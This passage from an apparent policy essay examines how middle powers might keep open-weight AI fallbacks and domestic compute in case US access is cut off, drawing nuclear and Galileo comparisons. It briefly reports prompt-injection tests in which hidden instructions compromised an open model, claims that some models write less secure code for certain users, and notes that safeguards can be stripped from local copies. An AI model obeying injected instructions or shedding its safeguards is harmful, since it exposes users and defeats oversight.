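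The Indian developer Sarvam has concentrated on such uses. It adapted its early model, Sarvam-M, from one of Mistral's, but in 2026 it released models trained from scratch, the largest with 105 billion parameters. Its systems are meant to cover all 22 of India's officially recognised languages. Joshi describes rural patients using one to get medical advice and book appointments through WhatsApp. Meta owns WhatsApp, so a real fallback would need another way for patients to reach the model.

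India is also getting a supercomputer from G42 and the American chip company Cerebras. It will be funded with Emirati money but located in India under Indian data rules. Its advertised speed is 8 exaflops (8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second), equal to about 8,000 H100s if both speeds are measured in the same way. Joshi presents the deal as a model of how middle powers can help each other. The deal diversifies India's funding, but Washington still controls exports of the chips.

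### What a data centre still needs from abroad

If the US banned chip exports, a country could still use the chips it already had, but it would have to keep the data centre running without its suppliers.

Hardware fails often in large clusters. Meta reported that when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the run about 220 times in 54 days. At the same rate, a site with 27,500 chips would have about seven such faults a day. Restarting the job fixes many of these, but some chips need replacing. If 5 per cent failed permanently each year and the owner had no spares, the site would still have about 86 per cent of its chips after three years. A broken switch or cooling system would do more damage, because it can stop a whole rack of 72 chips, but an owner can stockpile these parts fairly cheaply.

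Software is harder to stockpile. Nvidia's chips work with its own drivers and programming tools, and many operators pay for its management software. Copies already installed would probably keep working, but the operator might lose security fixes and support for newer models. Engineers could move to other chips, but they would have to rewrite and test much of their code, so they need to practise switching before a crisis.

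Who operates the site matters more in the first few hours. In June, customers who used Anthropic's models through large cloud companies lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the order applied to Anthropic. A government that runs an open-weight model on Oracle's or Microsoft's servers is protected from an order to the model's developer, but not from an order to the cloud company. According to Chatham House, most countries depend almost entirely on American cloud providers.

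The CLOUD Act of 2018 also lets American authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data, even if it is stored abroad. A Canadian government paper warned in November 2025 that such foreign claims put Canada's control of its data at risk. A country can face this threat to privacy without any threat to the service itself, and vice versa.

Washington could also put pressure on a data centre without a ban. Brookings suggests that it might add conditions to licences for advanced chips or tighten the rules on how cloud customers use them. The November chip rule already requires foreign data centres to disclose how they check their customers. An operator that refused to comply could keep its chips but might be unable to buy the next generation, so the effect would grow gradually as its equipment aged.

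Middle powers can reduce these risks by buying spare chips together and by supporting domestic designs of chips for running models, which are easier to make than chips for training them. Brookings recommends both, but accepts that neither would close the gap with the frontier.

### Which countries could run a fallback, and which could train one?

| Programme | Chips in use | Chips planned or on order | A large model trained from scratch | Main operators |
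| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | 6,128 in ABCI 3.0, plus company clusters | 27,500 from June 2028 | 172 billion parameters | Japanese |
| South Korea | At least 1,536 at SK Telecom, plus public purchases | More than 260,000 | 519 billion | Korean |
| France and the EU | About 24,000 in JUPITER, plus smaller sites | 13,800 for Mistral; up to seven sites of about 100,000 | 675 billion | European |
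| UAE | More than 4,000 in the government cloud, plus others | 5-gigawatt campus | 180 billion | American and Emirati |
| India | About 38,000, spread among companies | Supercomputer equal to about 8,000 H100s | 105 billion | Indian, with American clouds |

All five could run a stored open-weight model for essential services. South Korea and France are best placed because local companies have the chips, the engineers and a model they know thoroughly. Japan has similar advantages but weaker models so far. India has enough chips for selected services, although its government would have to secure them from several private companies. The UAE would first need to make sure it could run the model without Oracle.

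Far fewer middle powers could train a good replacement. South Korean and French developers have recently finished large models, and either country could probably produce another within months. Neither has yet shown that it could match Grok 4, let alone the models cut off in June. Mistral's site near Paris would make it possible to match Grok 4 with about a year of training, and South Korea could do it faster if it put enough of its 260,000 chips in one place. Japan should have the hardware in 2028. India has capable developers but would need a much larger single cluster.

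Although the UAE has spent more than any of the others, it currently mainly hosts foreign services. This could change if G42 used its own chips to train models, but the largest planned site is for OpenAI. Saudi Arabia is taking a similar approach with HUMAIN, a state-owned company that aims to build 2,200 megawatts of data centres.

These judgements concern what the countries could do with their equipment, not how quickly they would do it. You can't tell from a chip count whether a hospital has tested its software with a second model, or whether a ministry knows which cloud customers it would displace. CNAS names only India, South Korea, Britain and Taiwan as examples of places with working programmes in computing, models and data, and even they may never have practised for a cut-off.

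## How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

A country with a stored model and enough chips to run it could react to a cut-off faster than a country without them, just as Japan's plutonium would save it years if it decided to build a bomb. The two kinds of reserve differ in most other ways. Some differences make AI hedging cheaper or safer than nuclear hedging, and others make it less useful.

### Does the capacity keep?

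A government could store plutonium for decades and still make bombs from it. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a stockpile loses less than 0.2 per cent of it in fifty years. Reactor-grade material like Japan's ages faster because it also contains plutonium-241. Half of that turns into americium within about 14 years, which makes the material more radioactive and harder to handle, but it could still be used in bombs after decades in storage.

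A stored model doesn't decay, but it falls behind as other models improve. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into an index of general ability, and the best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In August 2025 the best open-weight model on the index was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 144.8 points, about 5 behind OpenAI's GPT-5. A country that stored that model and never replaced it would have been almost 18 points behind the leading model a year later. Switching to Kimi K3 would have cut the gap to about 5 points. For scale, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart. Many of these scores could be off by two or three points.

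Switching to Kimi K3 would be expensive because it has twelve times as many parameters as that Qwen3 model and needs far more hardware. A government could choose a small model instead. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics chips catch up with the frontier within a year. The choice is therefore between an expensive fallback some months behind the frontier and a cheap one up to a year behind.

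Chips also fall behind newer ones. An H100 calculates as fast as when it was new, but Nvidia's Rubin chip is about four times as fast. This matters more if the reserve is meant for training new frontier models than if it is meant for matching the performance of an existing one. For example, a cluster might be able to complete a frontier-sized training run in 145 days. Two years later, it would need about ten years for a frontier-sized run if such runs kept growing fivefold a year. But it could match the original model's performance in about 18 days if training methods kept improving at the rate that Woodward and Rogoyski cite.

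Ageing chips and models therefore hurt any country that wants to stay close to the frontier, because it has to keep replacing both. They are much less of a problem for a country that wants to keep particular services running.

### How far behind are the open models?

A bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima would still destroy a city, although the nuclear powers have had far more powerful weapons for seventy years. A country with such a bomb can deter an attack without matching those weapons. The value of a fallback AI model, however, sometimes depends on what everyone else is using, so a country that keeps one as a hedge has to consider how far it lags behind other models.

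Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones. The gap is larger than the roughly 5 points the frontier gains in four months because Epoch AI treats an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed model is clearly better, allowing for statistical error. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months. The true lag may be longer still. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more closely to the public ones, and American companies don't always release their best models.

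The lag also varies by skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, examines GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short security tasks, but on a long simulated attack it matched one from almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The improvement seemed to have stopped by October 2026, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which covers the newer GLM-5.3. Open models were also about seven months behind in Epoch AI's test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs.

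The newest general estimate is more favourable. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. It also reports that the same Kimi model scores 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65. A model only three months behind can still score much lower than the leader if the frontier has just made a large jump.

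A small average gap can also hide a large one on the hardest tasks. Kimi K3 was about 5 points below the leader on Epoch AI's general index, but far behind the best closed models in the July test of attacks on Chrome reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32 per cent overall on that test, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, so open models were improving quickly from a low level.

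The study covers only cyber skills, and only a few of those, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what the evaluators could run. Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on the Chrome test alone. The closed models ran without their usual safeguards, and the simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had no defenders and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The study is good evidence that Kimi K3 was well behind in attacking computers in July, but not that it was equally far behind in drafting letters or analysing accounts.

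### When do small gaps matter?

Leicht argues that small differences in AI ability may decide who wins in business and security. High-frequency traders already pay for expensive infrastructure to gain microseconds, and he expects similar pressure to spread to whole industries. He also thinks attackers and defenders of computer systems may be very evenly matched. He admits this is uncertain but considers it likely enough that a responsible government should not give up access to the best models.

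A small gap in performance between models can grow over repeated attacks. Suppose a bank's defences stop 99 per cent of attempted intrusions when they run on the best model and 95 per cent when they run on a fallback, and that each attempt is independent. Over 20 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18 per cent with the best model and 64 per cent with the fallback. Now suppose that installing software updates promptly and taking other basic precautions stops nine-tenths of the attempts that get past the model. The chance with the fallback falls to about 10 per cent, lower than the 18 per cent with the best model and no precautions.

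Leicht is therefore right that small gaps can matter a lot, but a better model may not be the best way to close them. Attackers have so far relied mostly on familiar weaknesses, which they can exploit without a frontier model. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Sending out updates faster would protect users from such attacks, whichever model they had.

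Many tasks involve no opponent. The research firm RedMonk argues that what matters in practice is whether a model is good enough, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of its analysis. RedMonk uses the Claude Opus and ChatGPT models of November 2025 as a rough standard, and thinks open models reached that level between April and July 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion.

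Sometimes a weaker model is the only one people can use, because the safeguards on stronger models block their requests. When OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, its staff asked closed frontier models for help and were blocked, so they used an open GLM model instead. Hugging Face's chief executive says that systems like this can stop millions of attacks. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* calls that overstated, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a criminal gang can.

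A fallback can also be less secure than the service it replaces. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by the company Gray Swan, in which attackers hid malicious instructions in material a model had to process. Within 15 attempts, they compromised one of Nvidia's open Nemotron models 94.3 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent. If a ministry moved its email assistant to a model like Nemotron, staff could keep working, but anyone who emailed them might be able to take control of the assistant.

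### Is there a line to cross?

Most states that built nuclear weapons announced it with a test. Israel has never confirmed that it has any, although American intelligence thought by 1968 that it could assemble them just by connecting the "last wires". Specialists agree that a state on the nuclear threshold has not yet built a weapon, but Levite and Dalton note that they disagree about whether enrichment above 20 per cent, experiments with implosion or something else marks that threshold.

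AI has no fixed threshold comparable to a country's first bomb. Officials can set one, such as 10²⁶ training operations, but ordinary models will soon reach it. GPT-5 led Epoch AI's index in August 2025, and less than a year later Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that scored 7 points higher. Levite and Dalton compare a nuclear threshold state to a climber who can stay at a camp just below the summit, with some difficulty and risk. A country hedging with AI would fall further behind every month if its capabilities stayed the same.

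The lack of a clear threshold in AI also weakens the hedger's bargaining position. A nuclear hedger can threaten to build a weapon that would change the balance of power, but a middle power gains little leverage by threatening to build a worse model unless it gets the best one.

In other ways, a government hedging with AI is better off than a nuclear hedger. It can buy another thousand chips without other governments having to decide whether this is their last chance to stop it. It also benefits from partial progress, since a fallback that can do half of a ministry's work is worth having, while half a bomb is useless. And it can set its own target, such as being able to keep its tax offices and hospitals running for a week without foreign AI. That target won't change unless those services come to rely on newer models.

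### Who controls the inputs?

Both kinds of hedger usually need foreign suppliers. Japan imports all its uranium and needs American consent to reprocess much of its fuel. But several countries sell uranium, and a state that has mastered centrifuges can build more itself. No middle power can produce advanced AI chips alone. American companies design most of them, factories in Taiwan make them with Dutch machines, and most of the memory comes from South Korea. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI.

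Model weights are much easier to obtain than plutonium, because anyone can download published weights, and one copy can serve any number of countries. They are also harder to take back. The United States could demand the return of its nuclear material if Japan broke their agreement, but demanding the return of a model would be pointless because nobody could check that a country had deleted every copy.

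A hedger still needs someone to publish the next model, usually a Chinese developer. According to @IT, Chinese models processed 4.5 per cent of businesses' text on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, in early 2025 and 63 per cent in July 2026. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* says that American companies release open models only occasionally, so developers can't plan around them. The think tank is arguing for an American alternative, but it cites independent tests for its claims that Chinese models are easier to hijack and that several write less secure code for some users than for others.

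A government that won't use Chinese models could use Amazon's Ergo, but by Raschka's figures its lag would be almost twice as long. Some developers are also restricting their models. TechInformed reports that Moonshot attached stricter conditions to Kimi K3 than to its predecessor, though other organisations can still run it on their own equipment. Alibaba restricted commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8 model, and Meta, once the best-known publisher of open weights, has kept its newer Muse Spark closed.

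A country that relies on Chinese weights is still affected by American decisions. Tom's Hardware says that Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because tighter American rules made it harder to rent advanced chips. American developers have also made their models harder to distil, which could slow Chinese companies that learn from them. The United States therefore influences how good a middle power's fallback will be by controlling the chips, and China does so by deciding what its companies may publish.

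### Can outsiders inspect it?

The IAEA can weigh plutonium, seal its container and return later to check that it is still there. Inspectors could also count chips, and a large data centre is hard to hide because it needs so much electricity. But a disk containing Kimi K3 looks like any other disk. Counting chips also doesn't show how they are being used, because the same machines can summarise medical records and search a neighbouring country's networks for weaknesses on the same day.

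This is not a serious problem, because AI hedgers don't have to reassure their neighbours as nuclear hedgers do. Levite and Dalton point out that a nuclear hedger can even use inspections to support its claim that it reached the threshold legitimately. A country that hedges to keep its tax office running has much less to prove. The United States is the government most interested in checking that country's data centres. It wants to know whether they serve Chinese companies, and its November chip rule already gives it a way to ask.

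Outsiders can measure the quality of a fallback AI model much better than that of an unbuilt bomb. UK AISI and CAISI, for example, published their test results on Kimi K3 a week after its release. Whether a government could put its fallback to work in a crisis remains uncertain, but it can find out by switching off the foreign AI service it normally uses for a day.

### What does protection provide?

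The United States can protect Japan with nuclear weapons that Japan never handles, and if the guarantee works, nobody has to use the weapons. An American promise of access to AI is different because the ally needs to use the model, perhaps millions of times a day, to get benefits such as better public services.

AI access is also harder to share. One nuclear-armed submarine can help deter attacks on many allies at once, but a chip answering a question from Berlin can't also answer one from Tokyo. Leicht therefore distinguishes a complete cut-off from two milder dangers. Suppliers might raise their prices or sell a weaker version, or they might ration access when they need their chips for training or for customers at home. A nuclear guarantee has no real equivalent of rationing. Woodward and Rogoyski add that a country could lose its service if its supplier runs out of money, since many frontier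 developers have debts that would be considered intolerable in most other industries.

An ally can see every day whether it still has AI access, but it may not discover whether a nuclear guarantee is real until a war. Still, the June cut-off showed that even an ally with working AI access can lose it the next day.

The nuclear comparison holds best for cyber defence, where a country can get some protection from a model it doesn't have. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies to repair their software, people who used that software in other countries became safer without having access to the model. The United States could go further and use models it won't export to find flaws in its allies' power grids and hospitals, although the allies would have to let Americans examine some of their most sensitive systems. This would not help a foreign company that wanted to use the model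 for its own work.

### Does the reserve earn its keep?

Unlike nuclear material kept only as a weapons option, chips and open models can do useful work every day, which keeps the staff who run them in practice. Open models may also save money. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, but an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. A ministry might choose an open model for routine work because it is cheaper, and would then have a fallback already in use.

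This advantage disappears if a government insists on domestic AI where foreign AI is much better. Leicht warns that a country which runs its whole economy on its own models and chips will be "broke by the time wartime comes around". He also fears that governments will protect national developers by making public bodies buy from them, and he says French officials already struggle with their approved video-call software. He would rather have close allies jointly keep one developer slightly below the frontier, such as Mistral, in business as a fallback.

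### What carries over

| Question | Nuclear hedger | AI hedger | Effect on the AI hedger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the capacity keep? | Material lasts for decades | A stored model falls about 14 points further behind each year | Hurts, except for fixed tasks |
| Is second-best enough? | A crude bomb still deters | Often, unless the task involves an opponent | Hurts in contests |
| Is there a line to cross? | The first weapon | No, the frontier keeps moving | Less leverage, but also less alarm |
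| Who controls the inputs? | Fuel suppliers, unless the state makes its own | A few chip suppliers and mostly Chinese publishers of weights | Chips hurt, copied weights help |
| Can others inspect it? | Yes, for declared material | Chips can be counted, but files can't | Matters little so far |
| What does protection provide? | Safety without the weapon | The service itself | Hurts, except partly in cyber defence |
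| Is it useful in peacetime? | Only as reactor fuel | Yes, every day | Helps |

The practical side of the nuclear model carries over best. Time is still the right measure, in months to a bomb or days to a working AI service. A large stock of one ingredient is still misleading, because a state with chips also needs engineers and tested software to run a service, just as a state with plutonium still has to build a warhead. Japan's thirty-year reprocessing licence is also a good precedent. A middle power could seek similarly long terms for chips and model access, with a notice period like the six months in Japan's agreement to give it time to switch to a fallback.

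The strategic part of the comparison is weak. Fuhrmann and Volpe disagree about when latency brings influence, but both assume that others fear the weapon a state might build. Few governments have reason to fear a middle power's fallback model, so it gives little leverage and is unlikely to provoke an attack. Its main value is keeping essential services running while the government negotiates or looks for another supplier.

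## Does AI hedging stabilise tiered access or undermine it?

A stored model that keeps hospitals and tax offices running probably makes tiered access more stable, because a country that can live through a cut-off has less reason to abandon its foreign supplier. Trying to match the frontier, or publishing the strongest models for anyone to download, could easily make it less stable. The outcome depends largely on why suppliers restrict access.

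Stability means different things to different people. Customers want fewer abrupt cut-offs. A supplier state wants other countries to keep buying its chips and models on its terms instead of moving important work to a rival's. Almost everyone wants dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-defended networks, to remain hard to obtain.

These aims can conflict. Washington would never cut anyone off if it gave up all controls, but criminals could then rent the least guarded models. Recalling every model with a flaw in its safeguards would limit misuse but drive customers away. If no country leaves, it may only be because none has an alternative.

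### Why a fallback could steady the system

A government with a fallback can tolerate waiting for the best models. If American companies get a new model some months before everyone else, the government can tell voters that no essential service depends on having it. Without a fallback, it has to choose between complete dependence and something like Leicht's $500 billion frontier project.

A fallback also reduces what a supplier can gain from threats. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who showed how states at the centre of a global network can coerce others by cutting them off from it. Woodward and Rogoyski add that such coercion encourages customers to leave, and that repeated coercion makes them leave faster. A customer with a fallback has less to fear from these threats and is therefore under less pressure to leave.

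Access can also fail for non-political reasons. In July 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and other companies argued in a joint statement that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect. Many of the signatories make or host open models, so they have an interest in saying this, but a country whose only supplier goes bankrupt will need a fallback however good its relations with the supplier's government.

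### Why it could weaken controls

The more organisations hold a strong model, the more chances a thief has to steal it. If each holder has a 2 per cent chance of having the model's weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 10 per cent with five holders and about 33 per cent with twenty. This risk matters for closed models that governments train or license, but not for copies of Kimi K3, which anyone can already download.

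A country that runs its own copy of a model can also remove the safeguards. Most governments would not want to, but their employees and contractors might.

Suppliers sometimes use their leverage for purposes that other countries would support. The United States stopped the South Korean and Taiwanese weapons programmes by threatening to withdraw its protection, and it got the United Arab Emirates to tighten its security rules in return for chips. A country with a good fallback could refuse reasonable demands, such as checking who rents its data centres, as well as unreasonable ones.

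Governments may also copy one another. If one country's reserve looks successful, its neighbours will want their own. This is harmless while most of them adapt the same open models, but riskier if many start training powerful models of their own.

Finally, suppliers may respond by tightening controls. Chatham House warns that a country which buys from American, Chinese and European suppliers may make all three suspicious, especially in defence and critical infrastructure. In his interview with Reed, Leicht asks why an American government worried about someone bypassing Fable's safeguards would sell Europeans the chips to build a similar model. If Washington refused, other countries would have more reason to hedge, and Washington might then tighten its controls again. But Leicht is talking about a frontier project, and a few hundred chips for a tax office would cause much less alarm.

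### When does cutting off a customer pay?

A simple example shows how a fallback can discourage coercion. The numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose a cut-off costs the customer 100, and a fallback replaces a share f of what it loses, so that the remaining damage is 100(1 − f). The supplier values each unit of this pressure at 0.5, because the customer may give in to some demand, and loses 20 in sales and goodwill by denying access. Its net gain is

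0.5 × 100(1 − f) − 20 = 30 − 50f

which is positive only while f is below 0.6.

| Share replaced (f) | Customer's loss | Value of the pressure | Supplier's net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 35 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 10 | −10 |

The customer needs only a substitute good enough that the supplier would lose more than it gained by denying access. But f measures the share of value the substitute can replace, not the share of queries. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes an investor who expects open models eventually to handle 95 per cent of companies' queries. If the remaining 5 per cent were worth as much as the other 95, f would be only 0.5, and the supplier would still gain more than it lost by denying access.

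The supplier's own loss matters just as much. If the government ordering the cut-off cared little about a company's lost sales and put the loss at 5, the customer would need an f of 0.9. This weakens the argument that heavy use of American models protects Europe, because the government decides on the cut-off but the developer loses the sales.

Countries that use their fallback every day also take business away from the supplier, which then has less to lose by cutting them off than if they kept the fallback mostly in reserve. If a customer had moved half its work to its own model, the supplier might lose only 10 by cutting it off, and the share the customer would need to replace would rise from 0.6 to 0.8.

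### When the supplier fears misuse

The result changes if the supplier is trying to prevent harm rather than win a concession. Suppose it expects attackers among the customer's users to cause it damage of 40 if it keeps the service running. If the supplier loses 20 by cutting the customer off but avoids that damage, it gains 20 overall, whatever the value of f. The fallback therefore makes the cut-off easier for the customer to bear but no less likely.

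A fallback can even make a friendly supplier more likely to cut off the service. Suppose the supplier counts 30 per cent of its ally's loss as its own. Its net gain from a cut-off is then 40 − 20 − 30(1 − f), or 30f − 10. Without a fallback, this is negative, so the supplier would keep the service running to spare the ally. Once f exceeds a third, the gain is positive and the supplier would cut the service off, knowing that the ally could cope.

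This supplier's decision could change if attackers can get the dangerous abilities elsewhere. If other models already provide a share g of those abilities, denial prevents damage of only 40(1 − g) and is no longer worthwhile once g reaches 0.5. A powerful model that anyone can download raises both f and g. The supplier then has less reason to withhold its own model, but more reason to try to stop the next downloadable model from being published.

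So the best reserve for stability would do most ordinary work (high f) but add little to what attackers can do (low g). Kimi K3 came fairly close last summer, because it was much nearer the frontier in general ability than in attacking computers. Later open models may not have the same profile, because the skills that help an engineer repair software also help an attacker break it.

The June order looks more like a response to fear of misuse than an attempt to coerce allies. Washington isn't known to have asked any allied government for anything in return, and it lifted the order after Anthropic added a filter. Fortune (2026) raises a third possibility, that the order had more to do with Anthropic, which Trump had attacked as a left-wing company, than with foreign customers. If so, those customers' preparations would have made no difference. The pressure on the UAE over Chinese equipment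 is a better example of a supplier using access as leverage, and it largely worked.

### How allies reacted to the June cut-off

According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost that access days later. The order also shut out foreign AI safety institutes, which worked against its stated purpose because the institutes were helping to find out how dangerous such models are.

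Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it is never a good idea to have only one option (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*). At the G7 summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France called the restrictions a "bad thing" and the reaction in some ways "strictly nationalist" (Grenada Chronicle). Politicians as politically far apart as Geert Wilders in the Netherlands and Gabriel Attal in France called for sovereign AI (AI Frontiers, *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, 2026).

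Others asked for better treatment within the system. The European Commission said that American controls should not discriminate, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). At the G7, governments tried to negotiate a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to the strongest models. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, took a similar position in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), calling for more, but "open", digital autonomy in Europe.

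Allies therefore wanted to keep their access to American models and also be able to manage without them, and hedging makes most sense for governments in that position. But their response was mostly statements, and some of the spending linked to the cut-off had been planned earlier. The EU, for example, launched its technology sovereignty initiative before the order. Companies were also moving to open models that summer because the leading closed ones had become too expensive, so the growing use of open models is poor evidence of a political reaction.

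Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the episode with 2013, when he was acting US commerce secretary and Edward Snowden revealed how American intelligence collected foreigners' data. President Barack Obama reassured Americans that the surveillance did not apply to them, which alarmed people in other countries. His administration later declassified documents and gave foreigners some additional safeguards. Even so, Europe's highest court has twice struck down the arrangements for sending personal data to the United States.

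The comparison is useful partly because few customers left American cloud companies after 2013, even though distrust lasted for more than a decade and led to lawsuits and new rules. Germany's chancellor called for a European internet, yet most European governments still depend on those companies. The same could easily happen with AI. Leicht told Axios that no other country has enough data centres or chip production to make Washington hesitate.

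### What happened when Europe built its own GPS

Europe had a similar argument about satellite navigation. In the 1990s it relied on GPS, which the American military runs. Washington deliberately degraded the civilian signal to an accuracy of about 100 metres and could have shut it off. The EU began planning its own system, Galileo, and in September 1999 its governments authorised talks with the United States, according to EU Monitor. They approved the project in March 2002.

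*Galileo and GPS* (Lewis, 2004) reports that American officials found the European explanation for Galileo hard to believe, because they thought there was no chance that they would ever switch off GPS for Europe. They suspected that Europe wanted a commercial advantage or some control over American military operations. French President Jacques Chirac said that without Galileo Europe would become an American "vassal".

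The prospect of a competitor improved GPS before Europe had launched a Galileo satellite. In 1996, President Bill Clinton promised to stop degrading the civilian signal within ten years. He stopped in May 2000, six years early, which Lewis attributes largely to fear that degrading the signal would encourage other countries to build their own systems. Hein, who took part in the negotiations for Germany, recalls in *Inside Galileo* that an American colleague thanked Europe for the best investment anyone had made in GPS, because Galileo had ended years of stagnation.

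Europe went ahead with Galileo despite the concession. Washington had removed the restriction but kept control of GPS, and Lewis doubts that even a share in running it would have changed Europe's decision. If a supplier offers better terms only after its customers have stopped trusting it, they may leave anyway.

The United States also had a serious military objection, because Europe planned to broadcast Galileo on frequencies that overlapped with a new American military signal called M-code. In a war, the Americans could not have jammed Galileo to deny it to an enemy without also jamming their own signal. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to the EU's defence ministers asking them to prevent this. The letter may have backfired, since European defence ministries had little influence over a civilian project and some people found it heavy-handed.

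The United States argued that Europe didn't need Galileo, then that Galileo should become part of GPS. In 2003 it accepted that it could not stop the project. Under a June 2004 agreement, Europe kept its signals away from M-code, and the United States adopted the European design for a shared civilian signal. The US Department of State's *U.S.-EU Summit* (2004) says both sides also promised open trade in navigation equipment. They must consult each other before effectively requiring anyone to use a particular system, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *GPS-Galileo Agreement*.

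The Space Review called the deal an almost total American victory, because the overlap would have given France something like a veto over American military operations. That is fair about the frequency dispute, but Europe still got the independent system that Washington had spent years opposing. The agreement probably worked because each side kept what it cared about most. Washington could no longer cut off Europe's navigation, but it could still deny navigation to an enemy on the battlefield.

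Users gained from having both GPS and Galileo. When Galileo failed for about six days in July 2019, most people never noticed because their phones kept using GPS. But the independence came late, as Galileo began its first services only in December 2016, after the plan for private companies to pay much of the cost had collapsed.

Galileo may also have helped a rival. China joined the project in 2003, and Lewis feared that it would use the partnership to improve its own satellites. China later lost interest as its BeiDou system matured. It had launched its first navigation satellites in 2000, so Galileo was at most one source of help. Still, a middle power that invites partners into a joint AI project would face the same risk that a partner uses the project to improve its own systems.

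Galileo supports the stabilising case, with two qualifications. First, Galileo matched GPS, while most AI fallbacks would be weaker than the service they replace and so put less pressure on the supplier to improve its terms. Second, engineers could separate the civilian signal from the military one by moving it to another frequency, but nobody knows an equally clean way to separate a model's ability to repair software from its ability to attack it.

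### Pressure on open weights, and the four-month clock

Chinese open models are the hedge most countries would use, and some American companies want Washington to restrict them. In July 2026, after reports that the government was considering restrictions, a group writing on behalf of 179 founders and member companies urged it to regulate dangerous uses instead of publication. Woodward and Rogoyski note that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite to officials that same week.

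In their letter, the founders drew a distinction that would suit middle powers. They accepted stricter rules for government systems that a company in a hostile country develops or operates remotely. But they argued that officials should treat a published model differently if it runs on domestic machines and the foreign company keeps no control over it or access to data. Under such a rule, Germany could run a Chinese model in its own data centre without its US supplier treating it as a Chinese customer.

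Earlier American controls helped create the open models that now worry Washington. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* says the chip restrictions made open weights more attractive to Chinese developers. These developers have too few chips to serve the world themselves, but if they publish a model, other companies will run it on their own chips. The restrictions do not fully explain the strategy, but they show that tightening control over chips can weaken control over models.

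Leicht warns that if a developer published its models four months behind the frontier, American defenders and companies would have only four months to use their lead. *Moonshot's Red Queen*, a commentary on Kimi K3, argues that restricting a new model for two months while defenders repaired their software was reasonable when open models were at least six months behind, but makes less sense as the gap closes.

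Suppose defenders need three months to find and repair the flaws that a new model can exploit. A six-month gap leaves them three months to spare, and a four-month gap leaves one. With a two-month gap, attackers get the model a month before the repairs are finished.

A middle power's model would shorten this time only if it came out before any comparable open model. Raschka estimates that a Chinese open model was about three months behind the frontier in December. A European model of similar strength released a month later would give attackers nothing new. A ministry that stores weights published last summer doesn't shorten the time. The warning would become more serious if Beijing stopped its companies from publishing model weights, because a European or Korean developer might then release the strongest open model.

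A developer can also follow the frontier closely without publishing its weights. It could reserve its best weights for its own government and a few allies, at least until tests showed that releasing them would add little to what was already public. The hedge would then protect fewer countries, but defenders would have more time to prepare.

Commercial pressure is harder to avoid, because a follower still takes customers even if it keeps its model weights closed. According to Interconnects, Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, has called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they threaten the income that pays for new data centres. Lost income is mainly a problem for the companies and their investors, but it affects stability if they persuade their government to respond, as two of them tried to do in July.

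### Would anyone sabotage a fallback?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argued that the great powers would not let a rival gain a decisive lead in AI. If one tried, the others could spy on the project, disrupt its training runs by hacking, or in the extreme case bomb its data centres. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction.

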